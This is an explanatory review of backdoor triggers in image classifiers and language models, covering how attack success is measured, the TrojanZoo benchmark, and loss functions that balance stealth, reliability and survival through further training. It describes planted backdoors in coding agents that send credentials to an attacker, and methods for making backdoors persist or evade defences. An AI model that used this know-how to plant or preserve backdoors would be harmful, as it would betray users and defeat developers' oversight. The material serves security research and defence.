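# Trade-offs among effectiveness, transferability and stability in backdoor triggers for neural networks

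## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is tested

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a coloured patch in a photograph, a phrase in a text, or something more abstract, such as a topic. Without the trigger, the model performs its ordinary task about as well as a model without a backdoor, so the usual check of measuring a new model's accuracy on test examples does not reveal the backdoor. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans" and models that contain them "trojan models".

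Attackers want a trigger that works reliably in the released model, carries over to other datasets, tasks or models, and keeps working after someone trains the model further. It matters at least as much to defenders whether one trigger can do all three or whether improving one property weakens another, because a defence can exploit a trade-off that attackers cannot avoid.

### From road signs to language models

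*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues used a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They trained versions of it to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They tried three sticker designs, with a separate network for each, and the networks misread 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs, the same networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on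 a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy makes the attack look slightly more successful than it was. The backdoored network scored 87.1% overall but only 76.3% on ordinary speed-limit signs, where the clean detector scored 88.3%. A user who checked the accuracy of each class might well have noticed the drop.

An attacker can train a single network to do its normal task and also detect a trigger, without changing its architecture. Gu and colleagues first consider an attacker who can change the architecture. This attacker could build one network for the task, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the first network when the second detects the trigger. Real attackers usually cannot add these parts, because the user specifies the architecture. When Gu and colleagues examined the sign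 detector, which was a single network, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

Language models can carry backdoors of the same kind. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A poisoned version agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong, if the prompt opens with a specific short phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of the questions correctly, the same as before it was poisoned. A trigger need not be a fixed phrase. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey triggers that range from single words to long templates, themes and the language of the prompt, and suggest treating a trigger as "a class of conditional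 patterns".

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake, without tampering with the model's training. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, because the attacker finds an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker creates one. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) add in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that an adversarial alteration is usually specific to one input and the attacker has to compute it from the model's behaviour, while a backdoor attacker freely chooses the trigger and can use it on any input.

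A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that fools a clean model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because its effect looks so similar to a backdoor's. The pattern depends on the model, though, and its success rate is usually much lower than a planted trigger's. Because these patches work on clean models, finding one that changes a suspect model's predictions does not by itself prove tampering.

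Ordinary data poisoning is meant to make a model worse overall, which lowers its measured accuracy, whereas a backdoor attacker wants that accuracy to stay the same.

### Some terms from training

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves them the opposite way.

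Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually to adapt it to a particular task. Supervised fine-tuning does this with examples that pair an input with the desired output. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, receives a score for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. (Gao and colleagues also use "teacher" and "student" for a pretrained model and the model someone builds from it by fine-tuning, which is a different procedure.)

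A network's feature extractor turns raw input into a more general description, such as which shapes an image contains, and a smaller classifier makes the decision from that description. Developers often download a feature extractor and attach their own classifier. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers, distinguishes two ways of training the result. Full tuning trains both parts, while partial tuning trains only the classifier and so leaves a malicious feature extractor unchanged.

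### Two routes of attack

In data poisoning, the attacker slips examples into data that someone else will train on. This is a realistic threat when developers gather data from volunteers or the open web, and Li and colleagues find that it is the most common assumption in work on fine-tuning language models. The attacker controls some of the examples and perhaps their labels, though in the "clean-label" version someone else assigns the labels. The victim chooses the architecture, the training method and the rest of the data, and the attacker may know little about them.

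The other route is to supply a tampered model, and Gu and colleagues describe two situations where this can happen. In the first, a user outsources training to the attacker, who receives the architecture and training data and can change anything about the training process, or even set the weights by hand. The attacker does not have the user's validation set, the examples held back for checking the result, and the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches some threshold. In the second, the user downloads a pretrained model from an attacker who had complete control over how it was made but may not know what the user will adapt it for. Language models add another variant, in which the attacker supplies a tampered adapter, a small package of extra weights that users download and merge into a model they already have.

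Both routes also require the trigger to reach the model later. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data. That description fits data poisoning well but tampered models less exactly, because their taxonomy also lists backdoors that attackers introduce through a model's parameters or source code without touching the victim's data.

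Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, which is separate from what the attacker controls. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack almost nothing beyond what any user can see, and grey-box attacks fall between. For fine-tuned language models, Li and colleagues ask more specifically whether the attacker knows the later task and its data, the victim's training settings and the defences in place. These assumptions matter for any report that a backdoor survived further training, because an attacker who knew how the victim would train had an easier job than one who had to guess.

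The supply of models has become a concern now that companies let AI agents run commands and handle files. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned that tampered models can lead such agents to take malicious actions. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique it demonstrated, but normal testing may miss it, and reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights.

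### The three basic measurements

Write $f$ for the backdoored model, $x$ for an ordinary input, $y$ for its correct answer, $\tau(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t(x)$ for the output the attacker wants. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of triggered inputs with } f(\tau(x)) = t(x)}{\text{number of triggered inputs}}$$

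The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway:

$$\text{FTR} = \frac{\text{number of untriggered inputs with } f(x) = t(x)}{\text{number of untriggered inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\text{number of untriggered inputs with } f(x) = y}{\text{number of untriggered inputs}}$$

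*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines ASR and clean accuracy in the same way for language models. Fewer papers report the FTR, sometimes under another name; *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls it the false positive rate. For ASR and FTR to be meaningful, the test should leave out inputs whose correct answer is already the attacker's target, since a model without a backdoor would also output the target for those inputs.

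In a hypothetical test of a backdoored sign reader, the tester photographs 400 stop signs twice, once with a sticker and once without. The attacker's target label is "speed limit".

| | Read as stop | Read as speed limit | Read as warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 20 | 372 | 8 | 400 |
| Without the trigger | 360 | 12 | 28 | 400 |

The ASR is 372/400, or 93%. The FTR is 12/400, or 3%, and clean accuracy on stop signs is 360/400, or 90%. The model misclassified the remaining 28 clean signs as something other than the attacker's target. The backdoor may not have caused the whole 3% FTR. If a model without the backdoor misclassified 10 of the same 400 signs as speed-limit signs, its rate would be 2.5%, and the backdoor would account for only half a percentage point. An FTR is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for a model that has no backdoor.

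The eight stickered signs that the network read as warnings count as successes only if the attacker would accept any mistake, rather than "speed limit" specifically. Gu and colleagues also tested an attack that required no particular wrong answer, and their network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly.

Attack success rate (ASR) is harder to measure for language models because they generate text rather than choose from a short list of labels, so the tester has to decide what counts as success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request as a success when the backdoor is meant to switch off refusals. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* checks for a particular label in one task, an attacker's web address in another, and specified security flaws in generated code in a third. ASRs based on different checks are therefore not directly comparable.

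Pang and colleagues objected to the standard metrics for a different reason. Most earlier studies of image backdoors reported ASR and the drop in clean accuracy. A single pair of these figures gives one point on the trade-off curve, which in their view was not enough to describe how far an attack could trade one for the other.

### Four properties that are easy to mix up

ASR can measure all four of the following properties. They differ in what has changed between the planting of the backdoor and the test.

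| Property | What changes | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Nothing: the released model, with the trigger it was trained on | Does the trigger work reliably? |
| Trigger generalisation | The trigger | Do altered or new triggers also work? |
| Transferability | The dataset, the task or the model, including a student trained on the backdoored model | Does the backdoor work in the new setting? |
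| Stability | The weights, through further training of the same model | Does the backdoor still work afterwards? |

A network that reads signs might have a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker. The trigger generalises if an orange sticker also works. The backdoor is stable if the yellow sticker still works after the owner trains the network on another thousand clean photographs of the same kinds of sign. The backdoor transfers if the yellow sticker also works on a student network trained on the first network's outputs.

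Some experiments test two properties at once. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which changed both the task and some of the weights. It makes sense to classify this as a test of transferability, because its main purpose was to test the backdoor on a new task. But if the backdoor had failed, the result would not have shown whether the new signs or the retraining caused the failure.

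The literature uses these terms much less consistently than the table does, and "transferability" varies the most. Gao and colleagues use the word for adversarial examples that fool several models trained for the same task, with no backdoor involved. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to poisoned data that an attacker designs on a stand-in model and then uses against the real target. Li and colleagues use it in a sense close to the table's, for a planted behaviour that spreads across languages, tasks or model families, and they treat persistence through further training as a separate goal. Other papers may call survival through fine-tuning "transferability", "persistence", "durability" or "survivability". It is therefore safer to check what the experimenters changed than to rely on the label.

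Li and colleagues also point out that individual studies do not pursue all of an attacker's goals at once. This limits what anyone can conclude about trade-offs, because a high ASR in one paper and good survival in another do not show that a single backdoor can have both.

### Stealth as the limit on all four

Stealth is how hard it is to detect the backdoor from the trigger, the poisoned data or the model's ordinary behaviour. It is best understood as a constraint on the other properties, since an attacker who did not mind discovery would have a much easier task. The acceptance test in Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario expresses part of this constraint mathematically. The user rejects the model if its clean accuracy falls below a threshold, and the backdoor is then never deployed.

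A trigger that responds to many variants of itself is more likely to go off by accident, which raises the FTR. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or users would see the odd behaviour and grow suspicious. They report that methods for cleaning a training set work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, so an attacker who adds more poisoned data to strengthen the backdoor also makes it easier to find.

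*BadNets* measured whether a backdoor survives retraining. On Swedish signs, the backdoored network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on stickered ones after retraining. A network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had carried over, though weakly. Strengthening the backdoor before retraining lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

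## How reliably a trigger activates the hidden behaviour

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over tests, so it depends on which inputs testers choose, where they place the trigger and how many attempts they make. Two careful testers who choose differently can get very different figures for the same model. Even a very high ASR may be mostly unrelated to the backdoor if models without one also give the attacker's output on the same tests.

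### Where the trigger sits

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in language models that work as coding agents. The trigger sat in text the agent read while working, and the target behaviour was a command that would send private credentials to the attacker. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model issued the command on 20 of 100 inputs with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work, but on only 2 of 100 with it at the first possible point. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7 and 6.

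A trigger's position in a request can affect how often it works. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested three attacks on two older chat models, putting triggers at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests. One attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 33 requests with the trigger at the start but only 9 with it at the end. Another attack on the same model succeeded on 33, 33 and 32 requests with the trigger at the start, middle and end. They concluded that position has "minimal effect", but the results for the first attack don't really support this.

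Position may matter less for some image triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack remained robust across all combinations of six positions and four sizes of a trigger patch. The effect of position seems to depend on the attack and the model, so an attack success rate measured in one position is weak evidence about the rate in another.

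### What a model without the backdoor would do

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran the same triggered texts through clean and poisoned classifiers. The table shows their results on film reviews with BERT, a standard language model at the time.

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
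| Inserted words | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| A particular sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| A poetic writing style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |

The clean model was trained without poisoned examples, yet it gave the attacker's label to almost four in five of the poetic reviews. Shen and colleagues found two reasons. Rewriting a review as poetry can make it so unlike the training data that the classifier mislabels it even without a backdoor, and it can also change the review's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

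They therefore proposed reporting the difference between the two rates, which they call the ASRD. This is a clear improvement, but when a clean model already gives the target label 79.5% of the time, no backdoor can add more than 20.5 points. Poisoning added only 13.9 points, yet it cut the share of poetic reviews that did not receive the attacker's label by about two thirds, from 20.5% to 6.6%. The difference alone can understate the effect, so it is best to report both rates.

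The problem also affects images. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes triggers built much like adversarial examples. They reached success rates of 41–76% on a clean classifier and 82–97% on a poisoned one.

Accounting for the base rate can change which trigger looks stronger. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, studied a vision-language model, which describes images in text. The attacker wants it to describe a different subject from the one in the image. A visible trigger, a small picture of the attacker's subject, achieved an ASR of 92%, and a patch with no recognisable content achieved 88%. But a clean model described the attacker's subject 43% of the time with the small picture and only 2% of the time with the patch, so the backdoor accounts for far more of the patch's success.

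### One attempt or many

If a trigger works with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a trigger has a $p = 1\%$ chance of activating the backdoor on each attempt, the chance that it works at least once in $k = 32$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 27%. A backdoor that seems almost ineffective in a single-attempt test may therefore still be useful to an attacker who can retry.

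Some published ASRs count single responses, while others count success over repeated attempts. Zhan and colleagues generated one response per input. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used the same kind of rule with 5,000 queries and reported a success rate of almost 100%. If the queries were independent, a success rate of 0.1% per query would produce an overall rate of 99.3%.

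Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the average success rate is again 1%, but the trigger always works on one prompt in a hundred and never works on the rest. Trying every prompt 32 times still activates the behaviour on only 1% of them. If the trigger instead has a 10% chance on one prompt in ten and no chance on the others, the average is still 1%, but 32 attempts per prompt activate the behaviour at least once on about 10% of prompts.

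The remedy is to apply the formula to each input separately and then average:

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

Here $p_i$ is the success rate on input $i$ and $n$ is the number of inputs. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this form for language models that make repeated attempts at problems. It never gives a higher result than using the average $p$, because further attempts on easy inputs soon add no more successes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that some problems have such low success rates that they remain unsolved after a very large number of attempts. Some triggered inputs may well behave the same way.

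Repeated attempts on the same input can also depend on each other. A model that always picks its most likely output gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input adds no information.

Zhan and colleagues found 2 successes in 100, but with only one response per input, we can't tell whether the trigger had a 2% chance of working on every input or always worked on two of them. Over 32 attempts on a randomly chosen input, it would work at least once 48% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

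False triggers also become more likely with repeated attempts. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the command in at most 0.06% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in 32 attempts could be as high as 1.9%, which is the appropriate comparison for an ASR that allows 32 attempts.

### The TrojanZoo benchmark

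Early studies of image backdoors used different triggers, datasets and networks, which made their ASRs hard to compare. Pang and colleagues designed *TrojanZoo*, released in 2020 and revised in 2022, to compare the attacks under the same conditions. It covered eight attacks and 14 defences. For each attack and setting, they made ten backdoored models and tested each one on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images.

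Their main datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), traffic signs, faces, and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, whose images are much larger. They measured ASR, the drop in clean accuracy, and the trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy. They also measured the model's confidence in the attacker's label when an attack succeeded, its confidence in the correct label on clean images, and how much the neurons activated by clean and triggered images differed.

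Enlarging the trigger made most attacks only modestly more reliable. Pang and colleagues widened a faint square trigger on CIFAR-10 from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 3%. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by less than 10% for most attacks, but by over 30% for one that disguises its trigger as a reflection. When they made the trigger opaque and allowed a 5% loss of accuracy, one attack reached an ASR of 99.7% with a single pixel.

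Transparency mattered more. The ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency passed 0.6, on a scale from 0 (opaque) to 1 (invisible). The formula in the paper reverses this scale, but the results only make sense with 1 as invisible. The next table gives ASRs for different datasets, where "faint" means a transparency of 0.8.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, faint 3×3 | CIFAR-100, faint 3×3 | ImageNet subset, opaque 3×3 | ImageNet subset, faint 7×7 |
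|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed trigger) | 72.4% | 64.5% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| TrojanNN (trigger pattern optimised first) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Reflection backdoor | 52.1% | 42.8% | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Targeted backdoor (random position) | 11.5% | 23.4% | 82.8% | 11.4% |
| Latent backdoor (designed to survive fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| Embarrassingly simple backdoor (adds a module to the network) | 10.3% | 1.0% | 100.0% | not applicable |
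| Adversarial backdoor embedding (designed to evade defences) | 74.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 12.0% |
| Input-model co-optimisation (trigger and model optimised together) | 100.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Going from 10 classes to 100 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of most attacks, by 7.9 points for BadNets, though the targeted backdoor did better with 100 classes. Pang and colleagues suggest that forcing inputs into one class is harder when they come from many classes. But the number of classes may not be the whole reason, because CIFAR-100 also has far fewer training images per class.

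The attacks that scored near 10% on the ten-class datasets and 1.0% on CIFAR-100 essentially failed, because chance would give about the same results.

Almost every attack with a faint trigger also failed on the ImageNet subset. Pang and colleagues conclude that more complex data needs a more conspicuous trigger. Part of the explanation may simply be relative size, since a 7×7 patch covers about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, while a 3×3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR image. But size can't fully explain the failures, because the opaque 3×3 trigger was even smaller and worked well.

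Small differences in the table may not be reliable, because the paper gives 52.1% for the reflection backdoor on CIFAR-10 in this comparison and 79.2% in others that appear to use the same setting.

### Buying ASR with clean accuracy

Pang and colleagues also varied the share of triggered images in the training data, again keeping the loss of clean accuracy within 3%. For every attack, a small sacrifice in clean accuracy allowed a disproportionately large gain in ASR, which they call a "leverage" effect. The effect was strongest for the attack that optimises the trigger and the model together.

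They rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 for each attack before plotting them. The curves therefore show that ASR rises most with the first small loss of accuracy, but not by how many points. An attack whose ASR rose from 95% to 96% could have the same curve as one whose ASR rose from 20% to 90%.

Still, the finding supports Pang and colleagues' objection to judging an attack by a single pair of figures. An attack with an ASR of 90% may be no better than one with 70% if its designer reached the higher figure only by accepting a slightly larger loss of accuracy. A small drop in clean accuracy is also poor evidence for a defender that any backdoor is weak.

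### Strong and weak triggers in one model

Newer attacks can put many triggers in a single model, and an average over them can hide the weak ones. The vision-language backdoor that Lin and colleagues studied lets the attacker choose a new target description after training and make a trigger to match. They made 200 patches and 200 faint-noise triggers and tested each one on 100 images. The mean ASR was 95% for patches and 86% for noise, but about a tenth of the patches and a fifth of the noise triggers did not exceed 80%.

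The spread was wider in a second test, which used 200 arbitrary captions as targets and 20 images per trigger. The faintest noise had an overall ASR of 54%, and only 29% of its triggers exceeded 80%. Lin and colleagues also report that their patches match BadNets, with an ASR of 100%. They chose the patches for that comparison from triggers that had already scored well, so the result describes their best triggers rather than typical ones.

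Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, trained image classifiers on data containing ten different triggers. When all ten shared a target label and the poisoned images made up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.5%, and the weakest trigger reached 94.0%. When the poisoned share fell to 0.2%, or about ten images per trigger, the average fell to 33.3% and the triggers differed much more, ranging from 1.8% for the weakest to 90.3% for the strongest.

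Li, He and colleagues think some triggers were weaker than others, but the triggers might also have been competing. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested for competition by training small language models on three triggers, first separately and then together. Each trigger's attack success rate changed by less than two percentage points. However, they poisoned far more of the data, 3% for each trigger, so triggers may still compete at very low poisoning rates.

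The order in which triggers are added also affects how reliably they work. When Li, He and colleagues added the triggers one after another, the first trigger's attack success rate fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they added the second, and to 2.5% after the third.

### What ASR at release can predict

A high ASR at release is good evidence that the backdoor works under conditions like those of the test, but it is a poor guide to how well the backdoor will work after more training. Zhan and colleagues released three models with an ASR of 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 8%, 20% and 7%. Further training can also change which attack ranks higher. In *TrojanZoo*, TrojanNN started well ahead of BadNets but ended slightly behind it after full tuning.

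One reason is that ASR cannot rise above 100%. Suppose one model gives the attacker's output a probability of 90% and another gives it 99.99%. If both always choose their most likely output, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second has learned the association much more firmly. Zhan and colleagues therefore measured the backdoor loss, which is the average of

$$-\log P(\text{attacker's output} \mid \text{triggered input})$$

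This loss is about 0.105 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. One experiment compared variants of a single backdoored model that differed mainly in this loss. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23% for the variants with the highest loss and up to 95% for those with the lowest. The comparison did not isolate the loss perfectly, but it suggests that testers should record output probabilities as well as whether each attack succeeds.

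A low attack success rate (ASR) at release is weak evidence that a model is safe. In Hu and colleagues' models, the backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught them the chat format. A developer who tested one of these models before that step could have concluded it was safe.

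## Putting several goals into one loss function

Training reduces a single loss, so an attacker with several goals has to combine them into one number or find a way to avoid combining them. A method that balances the goals badly can make the trade-offs between them look worse than they are.

### The standard objective

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues give a general objective for backdoor attacks on image classifiers. In the notation used above, it is

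$$\min_{\theta,\ \tau\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\,t(x))+\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training examples, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The term containing $\tau(x)$ is the backdoor loss, which is small when the model gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The term containing $y$ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps clean accuracy high. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the clean loss counts relative to the backdoor loss. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the triggers the attacker will accept, such as patches below a certain size. If the attacker fixes the trigger in advance, only the weights are optimised. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses the same two-part loss for language models.

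Papers differ on which loss term they multiply by $\lambda$. *TrojanZoo* multiplies the clean loss in one place and the backdoor loss in another, so a large $\lambda$ can give more weight to either one.

An attacker who only poisons data cannot set $\lambda$ directly, but the share of poisoned examples has a similar effect. If a share $p$ of the training examples carry the trigger, the average loss is $p$ times the backdoor loss plus $1-p$ times the clean loss, which corresponds to $\lambda=(1-p)/p$. At $p=1\%$, the clean loss counts 99 times as much as the backdoor loss. This equivalence holds only loosely in practice. When Pang and colleagues mixed clean and triggered examples in three ways with the same nominal weight, the ASR of BadNets ranged from 21.6% to 72.4%.

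### Adding more goals

Attackers with further goals can add a term for each one:

$$\min_{\theta,\ \tau\in\mathcal{R}}\ L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda L_{\text{clean}}+\sum_j \mu_j L_j$$

Each $L_j$ measures how badly the attack does on one extra goal, and $\mu_j$ is its weight. A goal can also be written as a constraint, which sets a fixed limit instead of adding a term to the loss. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) uses both methods to limit the visibility of its trigger, penalizing large triggers and capping how much any one pixel may change.

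Loss terms that compare a model's internal representations can serve different purposes. Adversarial backdoor embedding, one of the attacks in *TrojanZoo*, uses them for stealth. It trains a second network to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones by their representations, and trains the model to make that network fail. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) also makes the two kinds of representation hard to separate, but it first trains the network that generates the trigger and then freezes it.

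The latent backdoor, which *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced, uses representations to carry the backdoor into another model. Its extra term has the general form

$$L_{\text{rep}}=\Delta\big(g(\tau(x)),\ \phi_t\big)$$

where $g$ is the feature extractor, $\phi_t$ is the average representation of clean inputs from the target class, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between them. Suppose a user keeps the feature extractor and trains a new classifier that includes the target class. The classifier learns to recognise that class by its representation, and triggered inputs now have nearly the same one.

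The loss function can also train the backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) aligns gradients so that training on the ordinary task also reinforces the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues used three terms, one for the backdoor's strength, one for its compatibility with ordinary training, and one they call an anchor. After clean fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 74% with all three terms, against 20% for the plain backdoor.

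They then removed one term at a time. Without the strength term, the ASR after fine-tuning was only 5%. Removing either of the other two often made the model show the target behaviour without the trigger, and the ASR fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. The terms therefore complemented each other, and adding a goal to an objective does not always reduce performance on another.

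### A toy problem

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$. Loss A is $\theta^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=0$, and loss B is $(\theta-1)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=1$. Putting weight $\lambda$ on loss B gives

$$\theta^2+\lambda(\theta-1)^2$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so $2\theta+2\lambda(\theta-1)=0$, and therefore

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Loss A | Loss B |
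|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A solution is Pareto-optimal if no change can improve it on one goal without making it worse on another. Every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, because increasing $\theta$ raises loss A and decreasing it raises loss B. $\theta=1.2$ is not, because moving back to 1 lowers both losses. The Pareto-optimal solutions form the Pareto front. Changing $\lambda$ moves the solution along the front, but no value of $\lambda$ brings both losses to zero.

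The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the losses. Multiplying loss B by ten would change the solution at $\lambda=1$ from $\theta=0.5$ to $\theta=10/11$, or about 0.91. A weight that balances two goals well for one model and dataset may therefore balance them badly for another.

### Solutions that no weight can reach

The front in the toy problem is convex, meaning it curves towards the ideal point, where both losses are zero. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can therefore reach any solution on the front, given the right weights. Other fronts bulge away from the ideal point, and no choice of weights reaches the solutions on the bulge.

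Three possible solutions are enough to show this:

| Solution | Loss A | Loss B | Weighted sum, with weight $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| Q | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. But either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so P or Q always scores better than the compromise, R. As $w$ rises past 0.5, the best solution jumps directly from Q to P. Minimizing loss A while requiring loss B to be at most 0.7 does find R.

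It is unclear how often backdoors have fronts like this. The curves behind the "leverage" effect that Pang and colleagues found were strongly convex. But varying the share of triggered examples, as they did, works much like varying a weight, so their method might have missed any solutions on a bulge in the front.

### Letting the gradients set the weights

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the loss in someone else's training software. The modified loss combines the main task, the backdoor task and, optionally, a term for evading a defence. The attacker cannot tune the weights on these terms by trial and error, because they never see the data, the training run or the finished model.

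To balance them, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used multiple-gradient descent, an existing method that calculates the weights during training. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i=1$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss for task $i$. If the shortest combination is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no small step can lower all the losses, and the method stops.

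In the toy problem, the gradients at $\theta=2$ are 4 for loss A and 2 for loss B. The shortest combination puts all the weight on B, so $\theta$ falls to 1 and stops. Starting from $\theta=-1$, it rises to 0 and stops. If it starts between 0 and 1, it does not move. The attacker no longer has to choose weights, but the trade-off remains, and the resulting compromise now depends on the starting point.

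Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared this method with fixed loss weights on a network that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made the network multiply the digits, and another made it add them.

| Training | Main task | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

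The paper reports a gain in main-task accuracy of 3% or more, but these figures give 1.56 percentage points. The fixed weights were one third for each task, so the test does not show that automatic balancing beats tuned weights. The backdoored network scored 0.28 points higher than the clean one, which is too small a difference to suggest that the backdoor helped.

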